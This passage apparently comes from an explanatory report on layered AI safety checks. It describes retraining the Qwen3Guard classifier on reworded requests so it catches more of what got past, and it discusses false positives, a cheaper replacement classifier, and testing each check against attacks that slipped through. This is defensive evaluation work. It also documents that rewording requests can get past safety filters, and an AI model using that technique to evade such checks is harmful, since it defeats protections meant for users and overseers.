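Improving an existing check avoids the risk to the main model and need not add running costs. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on different wordings of the same requests, both harmful and harmless. The guard then caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, a far larger gain than any second monitor produced. When retrained without the different wordings, it caught only 42%. An early version reached 98% but flagged too much harmless text, and adding harmless examples from an over-refusal benchmark removed the gains on other tests. Karne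 tested the retrained guard on requests reworded in the same way as its training data, so it may do less well on real attacks, although it also improved on benchmarks it had not seen.

Not every improvement is worth making, as Yang's extra cloud rules show. Replacing a check can work better than improving it or adding another. For example, Anthropic's newest classifier system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older design and appears to be at least as hard to break.

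A company can compare these options by collecting attacks that got past all its existing layers and testing each option on them. Small collections give only rough answers. If a new check catches 10 of 20 such attacks, the true share could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and the break-even figure in the example anywhere from about $480 to $1,300. The company can also switch off each existing check in a test and count how many more attacks get through. If no more get through, even with a large and varied collection, removing that check would save computing power and spare users its false positives.
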